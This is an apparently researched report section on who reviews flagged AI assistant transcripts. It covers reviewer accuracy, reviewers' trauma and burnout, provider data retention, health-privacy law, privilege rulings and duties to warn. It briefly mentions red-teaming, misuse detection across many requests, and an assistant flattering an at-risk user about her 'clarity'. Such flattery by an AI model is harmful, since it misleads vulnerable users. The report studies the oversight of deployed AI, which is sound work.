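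Document reviewers also get more help. They have a written request, a case file and a supervising lawyer who can say what counts as relevant. This help matters, because in NIST's 2008 exercise the senior lawyers reversed about 80% of the markings that teams appealed. A reviewer of the tenant's chat has only the tenant's own summary of the hearing, without the judgment or the lease.

The comparison may be too pessimistic in one respect, though. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about which documents are relevant, but an appeal deadline is usually right or wrong. Reviewers of legal transcripts may therefore agree more often than Verizon's reviewers did about errors they can look up, and less often about strategy.

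### Ratings of legal AI answers

Recent studies of AI legal answers rarely have lawyers and lay readers evaluate the same answers. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025) checked an LLM judge against professional legal evaluation on 50 questions. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher than two other models in the professional evaluation, but a ranking of models doesn't show which individual answers were dangerous.

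In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), raters compared advice on a consumer dispute from several models and a human legal expert. The expert got the lowest average score. Eighteen raters thought GPT-4's answer came from a human, and 16 thought the expert's did. The scoring criteria called for a list of remedies, from contacting the seller to filing a case, which may favour a thorough list over a short answer that recommends only the one step worth taking.

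LLM judges may share lay people's mistakes about the law. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) gave eight models contract questions that earlier researchers had put to lay people and to legal professionals from elite law schools. Like the lay people, all eight tended to predict that courts would enforce unfair terms that a person had not truly agreed to, and most models' answers were closer to the lay answers than to the professionals'. The models were answering as ordinary people, so a judge instructed to reason as a lawyer might do better. A deployer shouldn't assume, without testing, that its judge would flag an assistant for telling the tenant that an unfair clause in his lease was binding.

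None of these studies used transcripts from a deployed legal assistant. Escher and colleagues wrote their own prompts, and they note that collecting real conversations about matters such as immigration could put users at further risk. The studies therefore don't measure how often lawyers or generalists would catch the tenant's deadline in a real review queue.

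## What the work does to reviewers

Fatigue seems to have hurt the accuracy of the attorneys in Verizon's review, even though they were reading business emails. People who review a therapy assistant's flagged conversations read about suicide, abuse and psychosis, sometimes for a whole shift. No study seems to have measured how this affects people who review transcripts from a deployed AI assistant. The closest evidence comes from social media moderators, therapists, crisis-line workers and police analysts.

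### Secondary traumatic stress, burnout and moral distress

Someone who has never been attacked can develop nightmares, intrusive memories and constant watchfulness from reading about attacks on other people. Psychologists call this secondary traumatic stress because the symptoms closely resemble those of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The standard American psychiatric manual now lists repeated or extreme exposure to such details at work as a possible cause of PTSD itself, as Woodhams and Duran explain in *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material* (2024). A related term, vicarious traumatisation, refers to changes in a person's beliefs, such as coming to think that nobody can be trusted. *An exploration of the personal experiences of digital forensics analysts* notes that researchers often mix up the two.

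*Burnout and Professional Quality of Life Amongst Crisis Hotline Responders* (Lee-Cheong, Alaverdashvili and colleagues, 2025) describes burnout as exhaustion, indifference towards the work and a feeling of achieving little. People whose work involves no distressing material, such as an overloaded accounts clerk, can also burn out. Moral distress is the strain of believing you know the right thing to do while rules or circumstances stop you from doing it.

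A reviewer who reads the lithium message could suffer any of these. If she dreams about the woman for weeks, that is a symptom of secondary traumatic stress. If by spring she closes similar flags without feeling anything, she may be burning out. If she was sure that someone should phone the woman but the company allowed only an automatic banner, she is suffering moral distress, and breathing exercises won't help much with that. The surveys below measured trauma symptoms, burnout or general distress, but not moral distress.

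### Surveys of content moderators

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 moderators at an international company that employs about 200. On a ten-question scale of psychological distress, 24% scored in the moderate-to-severe range. The figure was 35% in an earlier online survey, but anyone could take that survey, and moderators who were already suffering may have been more likely to respond. Neither survey had a comparison group.

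Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored four to five points worse on the 40-point scale than those who saw it less often. The earlier survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, found a similar pattern. These results may not mean that more exposure does more harm, because the moderators decided for themselves what counted as distressing, and a person who is already anxious may find more posts upsetting. Of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support, half said their wellbeing had improved since.

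*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) has better measures. The team gave questionnaires to 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About 26% scored above the cutoff for probable PTSD and nearly half above the cutoff for depression. Trained interviewers then assessed 19 moderators near Seattle and a comparison group of 26 people there who labelled data or did technical support and didn't expect to see disturbing content.

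| | Moderators | Comparison workers |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 26% | 15% |
| PTSD, by interview | 5% | 0% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 42% | 31% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 16% | 0% |
| Major depression in the past, by interview | 58% | 27% |
| Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire | 11% | 38% |

The questionnaire put five of the 19 moderators above the PTSD cutoff, and the interviewers diagnosed one. Such questionnaires identify people who might have a disorder, so headlines that treat the questionnaire's rate as a rate of diagnosis probably exaggerate. Gauthier and colleagues say moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but that ratio is based on three cases among moderators and none in the comparison group.

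They also report a very large difference in PTSD symptom severity at interview, with moderators averaging 5.6 out of 80 and the comparison workers 0.04. Part of this gap comes from the method, because interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. Just one comparison worker had one, so the other 25 seem to have been counted as zero. Even the moderators' average was well below a clinical level.

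The difference in past depression is harder to dismiss, but the study did not assess anyone before they started the job, so some of the moderators may have been depressed years earlier. The comparison workers were not especially healthy either, as their drinking shows.

Hours per day spent on distressing content did not predict symptoms in either group of moderators. Gauthier and colleagues suspect that the range was too narrow to show an effect, since most people spent about four hours or less. The best predictor was how often people had thoughts such as "I am a failure". Such thoughts are close to being a symptom of depression themselves, so this result is weak evidence of how the work affected people.

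### Lawsuits and diagnoses

In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators, who accused it of failing to protect them from psychological injury. The settlement didn't establish that the accusation was true. But in another case that Spence and DeMarco mention, a Spanish court ruled that a moderator's mental health condition was due to work.

The *Guardian* reported in December 2024 that more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya had been diagnosed with severe PTSD after exposure to murders, suicides, child sexual abuse and terrorism. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the dispute was still going on in November 2026.

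These cases are good evidence that the work can leave people seriously ill. They don't show how often it does, because the Kenyan moderators whom doctors examined were suing and were not a random sample of their colleagues. Those moderators had also seen images and videos, which a text-only reviewer would not see.

### Therapists and crisis-line workers

Clinical training doesn't seem to reliably protect people from secondary traumatic stress. *Personal trauma history and secondary traumatic stress in mental health professionals*, a systematic review, reports that 19% to 70% of therapists were affected in the studies that gave percentages. *Prevalence of secondary traumatic stress in nurses* (You, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites studies with rates from 22% to 84%. Ranges this wide probably reflect the questionnaires and cutoffs as much as the jobs. Woodhams and Duran cite a PTSD rate of 13%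 over eight months among Canadian lawyers whose work exposed them to other people's trauma.

The harm can also make reviews worse. *Who Will Save the Savior?* warns that secondary traumatic stress may lead therapists to misdiagnose clients and become intolerant of them. A psychologist in that state might dismiss the panic case as a man making a fuss about dinner.

Crisis-line workers are a closer match for live reviewers, because they deal with at-risk strangers they can't see. *Impact of Crisis Line Volunteering on Mental Wellbeing and the Associated Factors* (Willems, Drossaert and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found rates of poor mental health from 3% for suicidal thoughts to 77% for compassion fatigue.

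Even studies that use the same questionnaire can give opposite impressions. Kitchingman, Caputi and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of their role on telephone crisis support workers' psychological wellbeing*, studied 110 workers at Lifeline Australia, and all who completed the questions about secondary traumatic stress scored low. Lee-Cheong and colleagues gave the same questions to 136 Canadian crisis responders during the pandemic; 62% scored high and none scored low. The Australian study used the original scores, while the Canadian one converted them to a scale that compares each person with a reference group, so the same person could be "low" on one and "average" or "high" on the other. The Canadian crisis lines were also short of staff, and some responders were getting much heavier calls than usual.

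The original scores allow a rough comparison between crisis workers and moderators. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) asked 311 full-time moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company, the same ten questions for *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*. On a scale from 10 to 50, the moderators averaged about 21 and the Lifeline workers between 15 and 16, both in the low band.

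The Lifeline workers had several advantages besides their training. They worked at most one shift a week, spent under two hours of it talking to callers, and could turn to a support person during the shift. They were also older, with an average age of 49, while most of the moderators were 30 or younger. Any of these factors could account for the five-point difference.

Supervision is the protection with the most consistent evidence. In Willems and colleagues' review, volunteers with good supervision had less burnout and fewer damaged beliefs about safety and trust, and those with sufficient training also had less burnout. These are correlations, and happier volunteers may rate their supervisors more highly.

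Self-selection could also make helpers look resilient. In one study in that review, half of 20 new volunteers left straight after training, so a survey of active volunteers would have missed them. But the people who choose this work aren't always the least vulnerable. Therapists in the United States, Britain and Australia are more likely than the general population to have a history of trauma, which seems to raise the risk of secondary stress. Professional identity might help people make sense of what they read, though none of these studies tested this.

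Researchers do not seem to have given clinicians and moderators the same distressing material and compared how they fared. To separate the effects of training from those of working conditions, they would have to give both groups the same queue, hours and supervision, and assess everyone before they started. Until someone does that, a deployer has no good reason to assume that a psychologist can safely read more of it than a moderator can.

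### What is different about a transcript

Moderators often decide about a post in 10 to 30 seconds. A clinician looking for slow harm might read a month of conversations from the man with panic attacks and learn his sister's name and the route he takes to avoid the supermarket. Woodhams and Duran expect longer exposure to leave more in a reader's memory, but they are less sure how close attention affects memory. One theory predicts that working out what an event means makes intrusive memories less likely, while other research suggests it creates more cues that can bring the memory back.

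Their model is mostly untested, but the people it is based on are a good match for transcript reviewers. Many police analysts work from written statements and interview transcripts. Duran and Woodhams (2022), in *Impact of Traumatic Material on Professionals in Analytical and Secondary Investigative Roles*, interviewed 40 people in such jobs and heard about nightmares, crying and anger. In other interviews, analysts described carrying their keys in their hand and checking that windows were locked. These interviews don't establish how common such effects are, but they do show that a reader can be affected without seeing a victim or hearing a voice.

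Woodhams and Duran predict that video with sound is riskier than text alone, so an hour of transcripts may be milder than an hour of violent footage. But readers picture the scenes themselves, and a reviewer who reads about an assault in a kitchen may imagine it in her own, which ties it to a place she sees every day. Gauthier and colleagues found that among international moderators who reported a trauma, those who often think in images had worse PTSD symptoms. The smaller US sample did not show this.

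The best-known technical protections, blurring and greyscale filters, don't carry over to text. Savio and colleagues cite studies in which blurring or filtering images reduced moderators' negative feelings while they kept working efficiently. This works because a person can often recognise a weapon or a naked body from its outline. Reviewers of text have to understand the words to make a decision, and the distress comes from understanding them. Blurring a sentence makes it unreadable, and turning it grey makes it no less upsetting.

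A deployer could show reviewers a summary instead of the full transcript, but the summary might omit a half-sentence about stopping lithium on Sunday. It would be safer to show the full transcript with a short warning above it, such as "describes child abuse near the end". In some police units, a colleague reads the case first, and analysts say they value being prepared. An LLM judge could write the warning, though nobody seems to have tested whether that reduces distress.

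Crisis workers can usually answer the caller, but some lines tell volunteers only to listen. Willems and colleagues describe a study in which this left volunteers confused and vulnerable, and some thought of quitting. An auditor can do even less. She might read a conversation that ended three weeks ago and see the assistant congratulate the user on her clarity, but she can only mark a box. Moral distress therefore seems more likely in audits than in live review, unless the live reviewer also lacks the authority to act.

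Willems and colleagues found that not knowing what happened to callers and having no way to judge success contributed to burnout. *Experiences and wellbeing of Samaritans crisis line volunteers in Ireland* also links anonymous calls with a lack of control. One Canadian responder described a source of stress: "When someone ends the line and you don't know if they will be safe."

A deployer often won't know what happened to the user either. Sona's counsellors had contact details but reached only 42% of the people behind their alerts. When there is news, such as that a user came back the next day and had seen a doctor, passing it on would take little effort. But bad news might be worse for the reviewer than no news, and it could make her judge the next transcript with too much hindsight.

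### Which protections have evidence

Limits on exposure make sense, but the evidence for them is the disputed link between daily exposure and distress, and none of these studies assigned moderators to different limits. Hours may also be the wrong thing to limit. When the Ash team raised its threshold for a flag, the share of real risks among the conversations its psychologists read rose from 16% to 51%. In a batch of 20 transcripts, that is about ten people at risk instead of three. A deployer that improves its flagging software should probably also lower the daily limit, which adds to its staffing costs.

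Gauthier and colleagues recommend rotating moderators to other work for weeks or months, but they didn't test it. Rotation also has a drawback for transcript review, because a new reviewer won't know that a user is using shapes and colours as a code for self-harm.

The evidence for resilience training is weak. Savio and colleagues, who work for TaskUs, followed moderators through the company's programme of regular sessions during paid hours. Over about a year, secondary traumatic stress stayed flat and burnout rose by around one point on a 40-point range. Savio and colleagues conclude that the programme may have a protective effect. But the study had no control group, and stress could equally have stayed flat without the programme, especially since TaskUs screens applicants for resilience. The first survey also came about two months into the job, when some harm might already have happened.

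People who left may have been worse off. Only 131 of the 311 moderators completed a third survey. The published figures imply that the other 180 had averaged 19.4 for burnout on the second survey, against 17.7 for those who went on to the third. Some of the 180 had started too late to reach the third survey, so this is only a hint. Savio and colleagues argue that withholding support from a control group would be unethical, and suggest comparing two programmes instead.

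Counselling has mixed results. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used the company's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but no less general distress. Most respondents (61%) said the service made them feel valued or heard. Those who worried about its confidentiality were more distressed on every measure. Distress may cause the worry, but a deployer could still reduce the worry by paying for outside counsellors who report nothing back. Supervisors face a similar problem, since some analysts told researchers they didn't ask for help because they feared a transfer to other duties.

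Confidentiality can also hurt reviewers by limiting whom they can talk to about their work. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, international moderators who had talked to more people about their job had milder symptoms. A reviewer of therapy transcripts can't tell her husband much about her day, so she depends more on colleagues who have read similar things, and a contractor who works alone may have no such colleagues.

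Better pay is worth having for its own sake, but little evidence suggests that it prevents trauma symptoms. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, most international moderators earned $30,000 a year or less and most US moderators earned at least $90,000, yet 26% of each group scored above the PTSD cutoff. With only 19 people in the US group and very different costs of living, this comparison could easily miss a real benefit.

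Schedules get less attention than counselling, but crisis workers care about them. When Lee-Cheong and colleagues asked responders which kinds of support would help most, flexible shifts came first. Responders who worked more nights also had more secondary stress. Any deployer that promises live review within an hour needs reviewers on night shifts.

### Crowdworkers and people who test AI

Nearly every protection above depends on having an employer. A crowdworker usually has no supervisor, no colleagues in the room and no counselling, and loses income when she takes a break. If she rates suicidal messages for one client in the morning and abuse for another in the afternoon, neither client knows how much distressing material she has seen that day.

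Recent research on people who label and test AI outputs is mostly about working conditions. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America union, lists low wages, unpaid training time, time pressure and an absence of mental health protections among the problems US data workers face. OSHwiki, the EU workplace safety agency's online encyclopedia, says that many labellers report harsh targets, wage deductions and no psychological support. The union has an interest in finding bad conditions, but OSHwiki describes similar ones.

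*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) looks at red-teamers, who try to provoke AI systems into harmful replies. They play a part in the conversation, which may affect them differently from reading one. Many aren't formal employees, so they may lack benefits that cover therapy. *Locating Risk* (2025) calls the effect of disturbing tasks on such workers' wellbeing underexplored. It also points out that people get more of the sensitive material as software takes over routine labelling. None of these sources gives a rate of PTSD or burnout among people who review AI conversations.

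An opt-out is the most realistic protection on a crowdwork platform, but it depends on an honest task description. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) reports on design sessions with 11 workers, three platform representatives and 15 people who create AI safety tasks. The groups disagreed about how to communicate the risks, and platforms offered workers few ways to foresee or avoid a harmful task. The study collected ideas, such as filters that adapt to each worker, but didn't measure whether they help.

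Even an honest task description can't always warn workers about what a flagged transcript contains, because the client may not know until someone reads it. A task called "rate the helpfulness of a chatbot's reply" could contain a recipe, a tax question or a suicide note. Workers also need to be able to stop halfway through and still get paid, or those who most need the money will keep reading. If a task upsets a worker and she never takes another, the platform records an inactive account, and the deployer won't learn that anything went wrong.

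## Who may read the transcripts, and what reading obliges them to do

Before choosing between psychologists, moderators and crowdworkers, a deployer has to find out whether any of them may read the transcript. If the woman who stopped her lithium wrote to ChatGPT from her own account, OpenAI would store the conversation, and its staff could read it if it reached one of the company's review queues. If she wrote instead to her hospital's assistant, built on the same model under a contract that switches off storage, OpenAI's reviewers would never see the message. Nobody would read it unless the hospital had its own reviewers.

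### What the model provider keeps

OpenAI's terms for businesses that build on its models allow fairly wide access by default. The company keeps prompts, replies and its classifiers' results for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and longer when required by law or needed to protect its services or other people. It doesn't train on this text unless the customer opts in.

A customer can apply for stricter terms called Zero Data Retention. OpenAI then discards the text once it has processed the request, and its staff cannot review it. The customer becomes responsible for making sure users follow OpenAI's policies, and for any moderation or reporting the law requires. The setting doesn't cover every feature. If a developer uses OpenAI's tool for storing ongoing conversations, those conversations stay on OpenAI's servers until someone deletes them, even with Zero Data Retention turned on.

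Anthropic's standard business terms are similar. Anthropic deletes the text within 30 days unless it needs longer to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. Even under a zero-retention agreement, Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results and can store text to combat misuse.

In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and replies from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question. No employee can read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, including after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records every access.

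| Arrangement | What the provider stores | Whether its staff can read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Prompts and replies, up to 30 days | Possible |
| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention | No text after the request | No |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | Encrypted text | Only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Text its classifiers flag | Yes |
| Anthropic, zero retention | Classifier results, and text in cases of misuse or legal need | Possible in those cases |
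| Anthropic, most capable models | All text, 30 days | Approved reviewers only |

OpenAI can impose Safety Retention on a particular customer, with written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under every arrangement, it also keeps images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse.

Private Retention uses Private Safety Processing, a system OpenAI previewed in August 2026. Software looks for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI's staff learn only the type of problem and its severity. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the text, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The hospital's reviewer can therefore read the conversation but can't see whether other customers are getting the same odd request. OpenAI's staff may learn of such a pattern, but they can't read the text that would explain it unless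 the customer shares it. Software still has to process the text, so a promise that no employee can see a conversation doesn't mean that nothing examines it.

Who may read the transcripts also depends on where the deployer buys the model. Anthropic's *API and data retention* names Anthropic as the data processor, the company that handles data on a customer's behalf, when a customer buys Claude directly or through Microsoft Foundry. On Amazon Bedrock, and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company is the processor and its own terms apply. Different outsiders might therefore read patients' messages at two hospitals that run the same model. Google has separate terms for its own Gemini models, as Microsoft does for the OpenAI models it sells.

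People with personal accounts have less control. Anthropic's consumer policy, as archived in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, lets users opt out of having their chats used for training, except for chats flagged for safety review. But people with personal accounts can sometimes get more help. OpenAI does not offer Trusted Contact on business or university accounts, so a student who talks about suicide on a university account can't reach a human reviewer that way.

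### When health privacy law applies

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies only when certain organizations hold the information. It binds health insurers, most clinics and hospitals, and the contractors that handle patient data for them. If the woman's psychiatrist had given her the assistant as part of her treatment, HIPAA would cover her messages, and the company behind the app would need a business associate agreement with the clinic. If she had bought the same app herself from an app store, HIPAA usually wouldn't apply.

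HIPAA's minimum-necessary standard requires an organisation to limit the information it uses or shares to what the task needs. The standard does not apply when a clinician requests information to treat a patient, so the patient's therapist could ask the company for months of conversations. It does apply to someone checking the assistant's quality, but a hospital can give that person a whole record if it can justify the need, and looking for harm that builds over weeks seems a good justification.

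HIPAA doesn't require reviewers to hold a clinical licence. A hospital could use trained generalists on its own staff or at a contractor that has signed the right agreement. It would struggle to bring anonymous crowdworkers under either arrangement, so they could realistically see only text without identifying details. The model provider's staff may be able to see more. OpenAI's health-data agreements with customers can cover patient data even under Safety Retention, when its staff may read flagged text. A hospital that wants to prevent this access has to check the retention terms as well as the health-data agreement.

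Apps not covered by HIPAA still face some limits. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises. Washington State's My Health My Data Act (2023) generally requires a company to get consent before it collects or shares more health data than it needs to provide the service a person asked for. Whether human safety review counts as part of that service may depend on how the app described itself.

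European law applies according to the type of data, so it covers wellness apps that HIPAA does not. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU. It prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Another exception covers care by professionals who have a duty of secrecy, which gives a clinic's own psychologist a clearer basis for reading a patient's transcript than a moderator at a software company. The exception for protecting someone's life applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, and someone who is typing messages to an AI can usually consent.

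OpenAI relies on its "legitimate interests", a looser legal basis, to process the names and phone numbers of trusted contacts in Europe. That basis may be enough for those details, but a company can't rely on it alone to read about someone's bipolar disorder.

US states have started to regulate mental-health chatbots, and the laws they passed in 2025 differ a lot. Illinois bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may not let the AI communicate with clients as a therapist, and must review and approve any treatment recommendation it produces. The law therefore requires expert review for anything that counts as therapy, but exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. Utah requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and restricts the sale and sharing of what users type. California and New York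 require companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services, but neither state requires a person to read the conversation.

### Lawyer–client privilege

Attorney–client privilege usually lets a client stop a court from forcing the client or the lawyer to reveal confidential communications made for the purpose of legal advice. A related rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material that someone prepares for a lawsuit. In 2026, US courts began to decide whether either rule covers conversations with AI.

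In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read approximately 31 documents recording a defendant's exchanges with Claude. Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to work out his defence and then given the results to his lawyers. Rakoff rejected the claim of attorney-client privilege because Claude isn't a lawyer and the conversations weren't confidential, since Anthropic's consumer privacy policy let the company collect them, train on them and disclose them to third parties. Whether Heppner was seeking legal advice was a closer question. Rakoff observed that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent. They hadn't, so the work-product claim failed too.

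*Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (Kelly, Pencook and colleagues, 2026) explains that three other trial courts were more protective. These courts considered work product protection, which a person loses only by disclosing the material to an opponent or making it much easier for the opponent to get.

| Case | Who used the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco* (Michigan, February) | A plaintiff without a lawyer | The chats stayed protected |
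| *United States v. Heppner* (New York, February) | A defendant, without his lawyers' direction | No protection |
| *Morgan v. V2X* (Colorado, March) | A plaintiff preparing his own case | Use of AI did not forfeit protection, but he had to name the tool |
| *Tate v. Legacy* (Texas, June) | A company's principal, not a lawyer | Mostly protected, but the company had to list the case documents shared with ChatGPT |

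Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* argues that the New York and Michigan courts applied the same principles to different facts. That seems to explain much of the conflict, since the confidentiality of a consumer app matters more to privilege than to work product. But the Texas judge expressly rejected the *Heppner* approach, and no appeals court had ruled on the question by June.

The tenant who missed his appeal deadline had no lawyer. Under the Michigan ruling, his landlord might not be able to get his chats about the appeal. Attorney-client privilege probably wouldn't cover them, even if the deployer paid housing lawyers to review flagged conversations, because those lawyers would be working for the deployer. A law firm that gave its clients an assistant and had its own lawyers review the transcripts would have a stronger claim to privilege, though no court has tested this. Sidley's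 *Generative AI and Privilege* (2026) warns that using a private system isn't enough, because confidentiality is only one element of privilege.

In *Heppner*, the court relied on what Anthropic's policy allowed and made no finding that an employee had read the chats. A company that deploys an AI legal assistant could therefore weaken its users' claims to privilege by reserving a broad right for people to review chats, even if it never uses that right. Narrower terms would help, such as a promise that only named staff will read flagged chats, for safety, under a duty of confidentiality.

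Reviewers who use AI can cause a similar problem. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a defendant gave an AI coding program access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive. In December 2026 a Kansas judge ruled that giving the program access counted as submitting the files to it (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). The ruling interprets one court order, but a reviewer who lets an AI agent search a folder of transcripts should assume she may be sharing them.

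### Ways to protect users from their reviewers

Consent is the usual starting point, but it can mean very different things. The people in the Ash audit had agreed to share their data for research. Heppner had accepted a privacy policy, as every Claude user does, and the court treated that as notice that the conversations weren't confidential. Few people read such policies before typing about their own lives, so accepting one protects the company more than the user.

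A notice at the moment of review is more informative. But the Trusted Contact warning is about notifying the contact, so a user could easily miss that a stranger is about to read the chat. A plainer message might be "A trained member of our staff may read this conversation to check that you're safe." Some users would find that reassuring, but others might stop talking, which would make them harder to help. A warning also suits self-harm better than threats, since it could prompt someone planning an attack to move to another app.

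Removing identifying details reduces the harm if a transcript leaks or a reviewer recognises someone. HIPAA allows two methods. An organisation can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, most dates and places smaller than a state, or it can have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. Neither method works perfectly on long conversations, because people can be recognisable from their stories. For example, a man's teammates could recognise him if he mentions his panic attacks, his Tuesday football game and his sister's restaurant booking.

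These details can also be what a clinician needs. Suppose the woman told the assistant three weeks ago that she took an overdose the last time she stopped lithium. Her flagged message doesn't mention the overdose. A clinician's view depends on how much of this the deployer shows her:

| What the reviewer sees | What a clinician could conclude |
|---|---|
| Full conversations, with names and dates | She stopped four days ago and overdosed last time, so someone should contact her tonight |
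| Full conversations, with roles for names and intervals for dates | The same, but someone else would have to make the call |
| The flagged message, with the drug and the day removed | Someone stopped taking something at some point and feels better |
| A summary of many users' chats | People often discuss changing their medication |

The second row keeps nearly all the clinical information. "Stopped lithium four days before this message" is as useful as the date, and "sister" is usually as useful as her name. The third row protects the woman's privacy better than any other version about her alone, but it would lead many clinicians to close the flag. It could also lower agreement among those who kept it open, since HealthBench physicians disagreed most when facts about the user were missing.

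A deployer could give reviewers the second version first and let them request names or earlier conversations if they record a reason. In an emergency, a colleague with access to contact details could make the call, so the clinician would not need to know the woman's name. Excerpts are a riskier starting point because reviewers then depend on an earlier selection of what matters, usually made by software.

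An access log discourages reviewers from looking up a neighbour or an ex-husband and lets someone find out later if they did, though it doesn't hide anything from them. It works only if someone other than the reviewers checks it. Anthropic offers some business customers logs of its staff's access, so that the customers can check for themselves.

Aggregate analysis exposes the least text. In Clio, a system that Anthropic described in 2024, a language model summarises each conversation without private details, then software groups similar summaries and gives each group a title and description. Analysts see the groups, except those too small to hide an individual. A deployer could use a similar system to notice that many users are asking its therapy assistant for excuses to stay at home, even if nobody had thought to write a rule about avoidance. It could then give a clinician a sample of those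 conversations to review. But a system designed to hide individuals can't identify a particular user who needs a call tonight, and if her situation is rare, the analysis may leave out her conversation altogether.

Courts can also order transcripts released to readers whom neither the user nor the deployer chose, even if the deployer has promised that only certain staff will read them. In a copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, despite objections about users' privacy. In December 2026, another judge ordered the release of most of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

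### Duties that reading can create

In 1969 a student at the University of California told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and the student killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, the therapist may have to warn the victim, call the police or take other steps.

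Many states adopted a version of this duty. Others allow therapists to break confidentiality but don't require it. In California, therapists can now be liable only if a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. They can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. The rule concerns danger to other people. A therapist whose patient is suicidal has a separate duty to treat the patient competently, which may involve calling someone.

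The *Tarasoff* duty arises from the relationship between therapist and patient, because US law doesn't generally require people to protect strangers from one another. Grow Therapy's therapists, who receive alerts about their own clients, have such a relationship. A psychologist who audits de-identified transcripts for a software company almost certainly doesn't, and may be unable to identify the user. The difficult case is a clinician who reviews live flags for a company and can see the account.

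*Stanley v. McCarver* (2004) suggests how a court might approach that problem. A radiologist checked a job applicant's chest X-ray for her prospective employer and noticed an abnormality, but nobody told the applicant, who later learned that she had lung cancer. Arizona's Supreme Court held that the radiologist could owe her a duty of care even though she wasn't his patient. By the same reasoning, a psychiatrist who recognises the danger in the lithium message might have a duty to the woman, at least to report it to a colleague who could act. Courts in other states may disagree, and applying the ruling to chatbot transcripts would be new.

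Moderators don't have a clinical licence, so lawsuits over their decisions focus on what their employer owed. In its motion to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI denies having a psychotherapist's special duty to warn, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI also argues that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn.

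OpenAI's argument that it differs from a therapist has some merit. A therapist knows the patient, has training in assessing violence and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week, while a provider handles millions of conversations, many of them fiction or jokes. But plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI's reviewers were looking at a particular account and had already judged it serious enough to ban. The California judge may never decide this, since OpenAI also wants the cases moved to British Columbia, where *Tarasoff* isn't binding.

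Some reporting duties don't depend on a clinical relationship. US providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, although federal law doesn't require them to search for it. For most other dangers, privacy law permits disclosure but doesn't require it. HIPAA lets clinics disclose information to prevent a serious and imminent threat. The Stored Communications Act restricts what communications companies may reveal, but makes an exception for emergencies involving a risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI cited that Act when it tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge conversations secret, but the judge found that the company hadn't shown the Act applies to ChatGPT.

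### The argument for not looking

If knowing about a dangerous conversation can create duties, a deployer might decide it is safer not to look. According to 정's column, a court may treat a company that uses software and people to look for such conversations as being in control of the risk, which could leave it more exposed to liability than a company that never looked. Reporting a user carries a different risk, because under South Korean law a company that gives conversations to the police may have to defend itself by showing that there was an urgent threat to life or safety.

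This worry has a precedent. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Another court had earlier cleared CompuServe, which didn't review what it carried. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from most liability for users' posts and protects good-faith moderation. It is unclear how far that law protects a company when its own model wrote the harmful reply.

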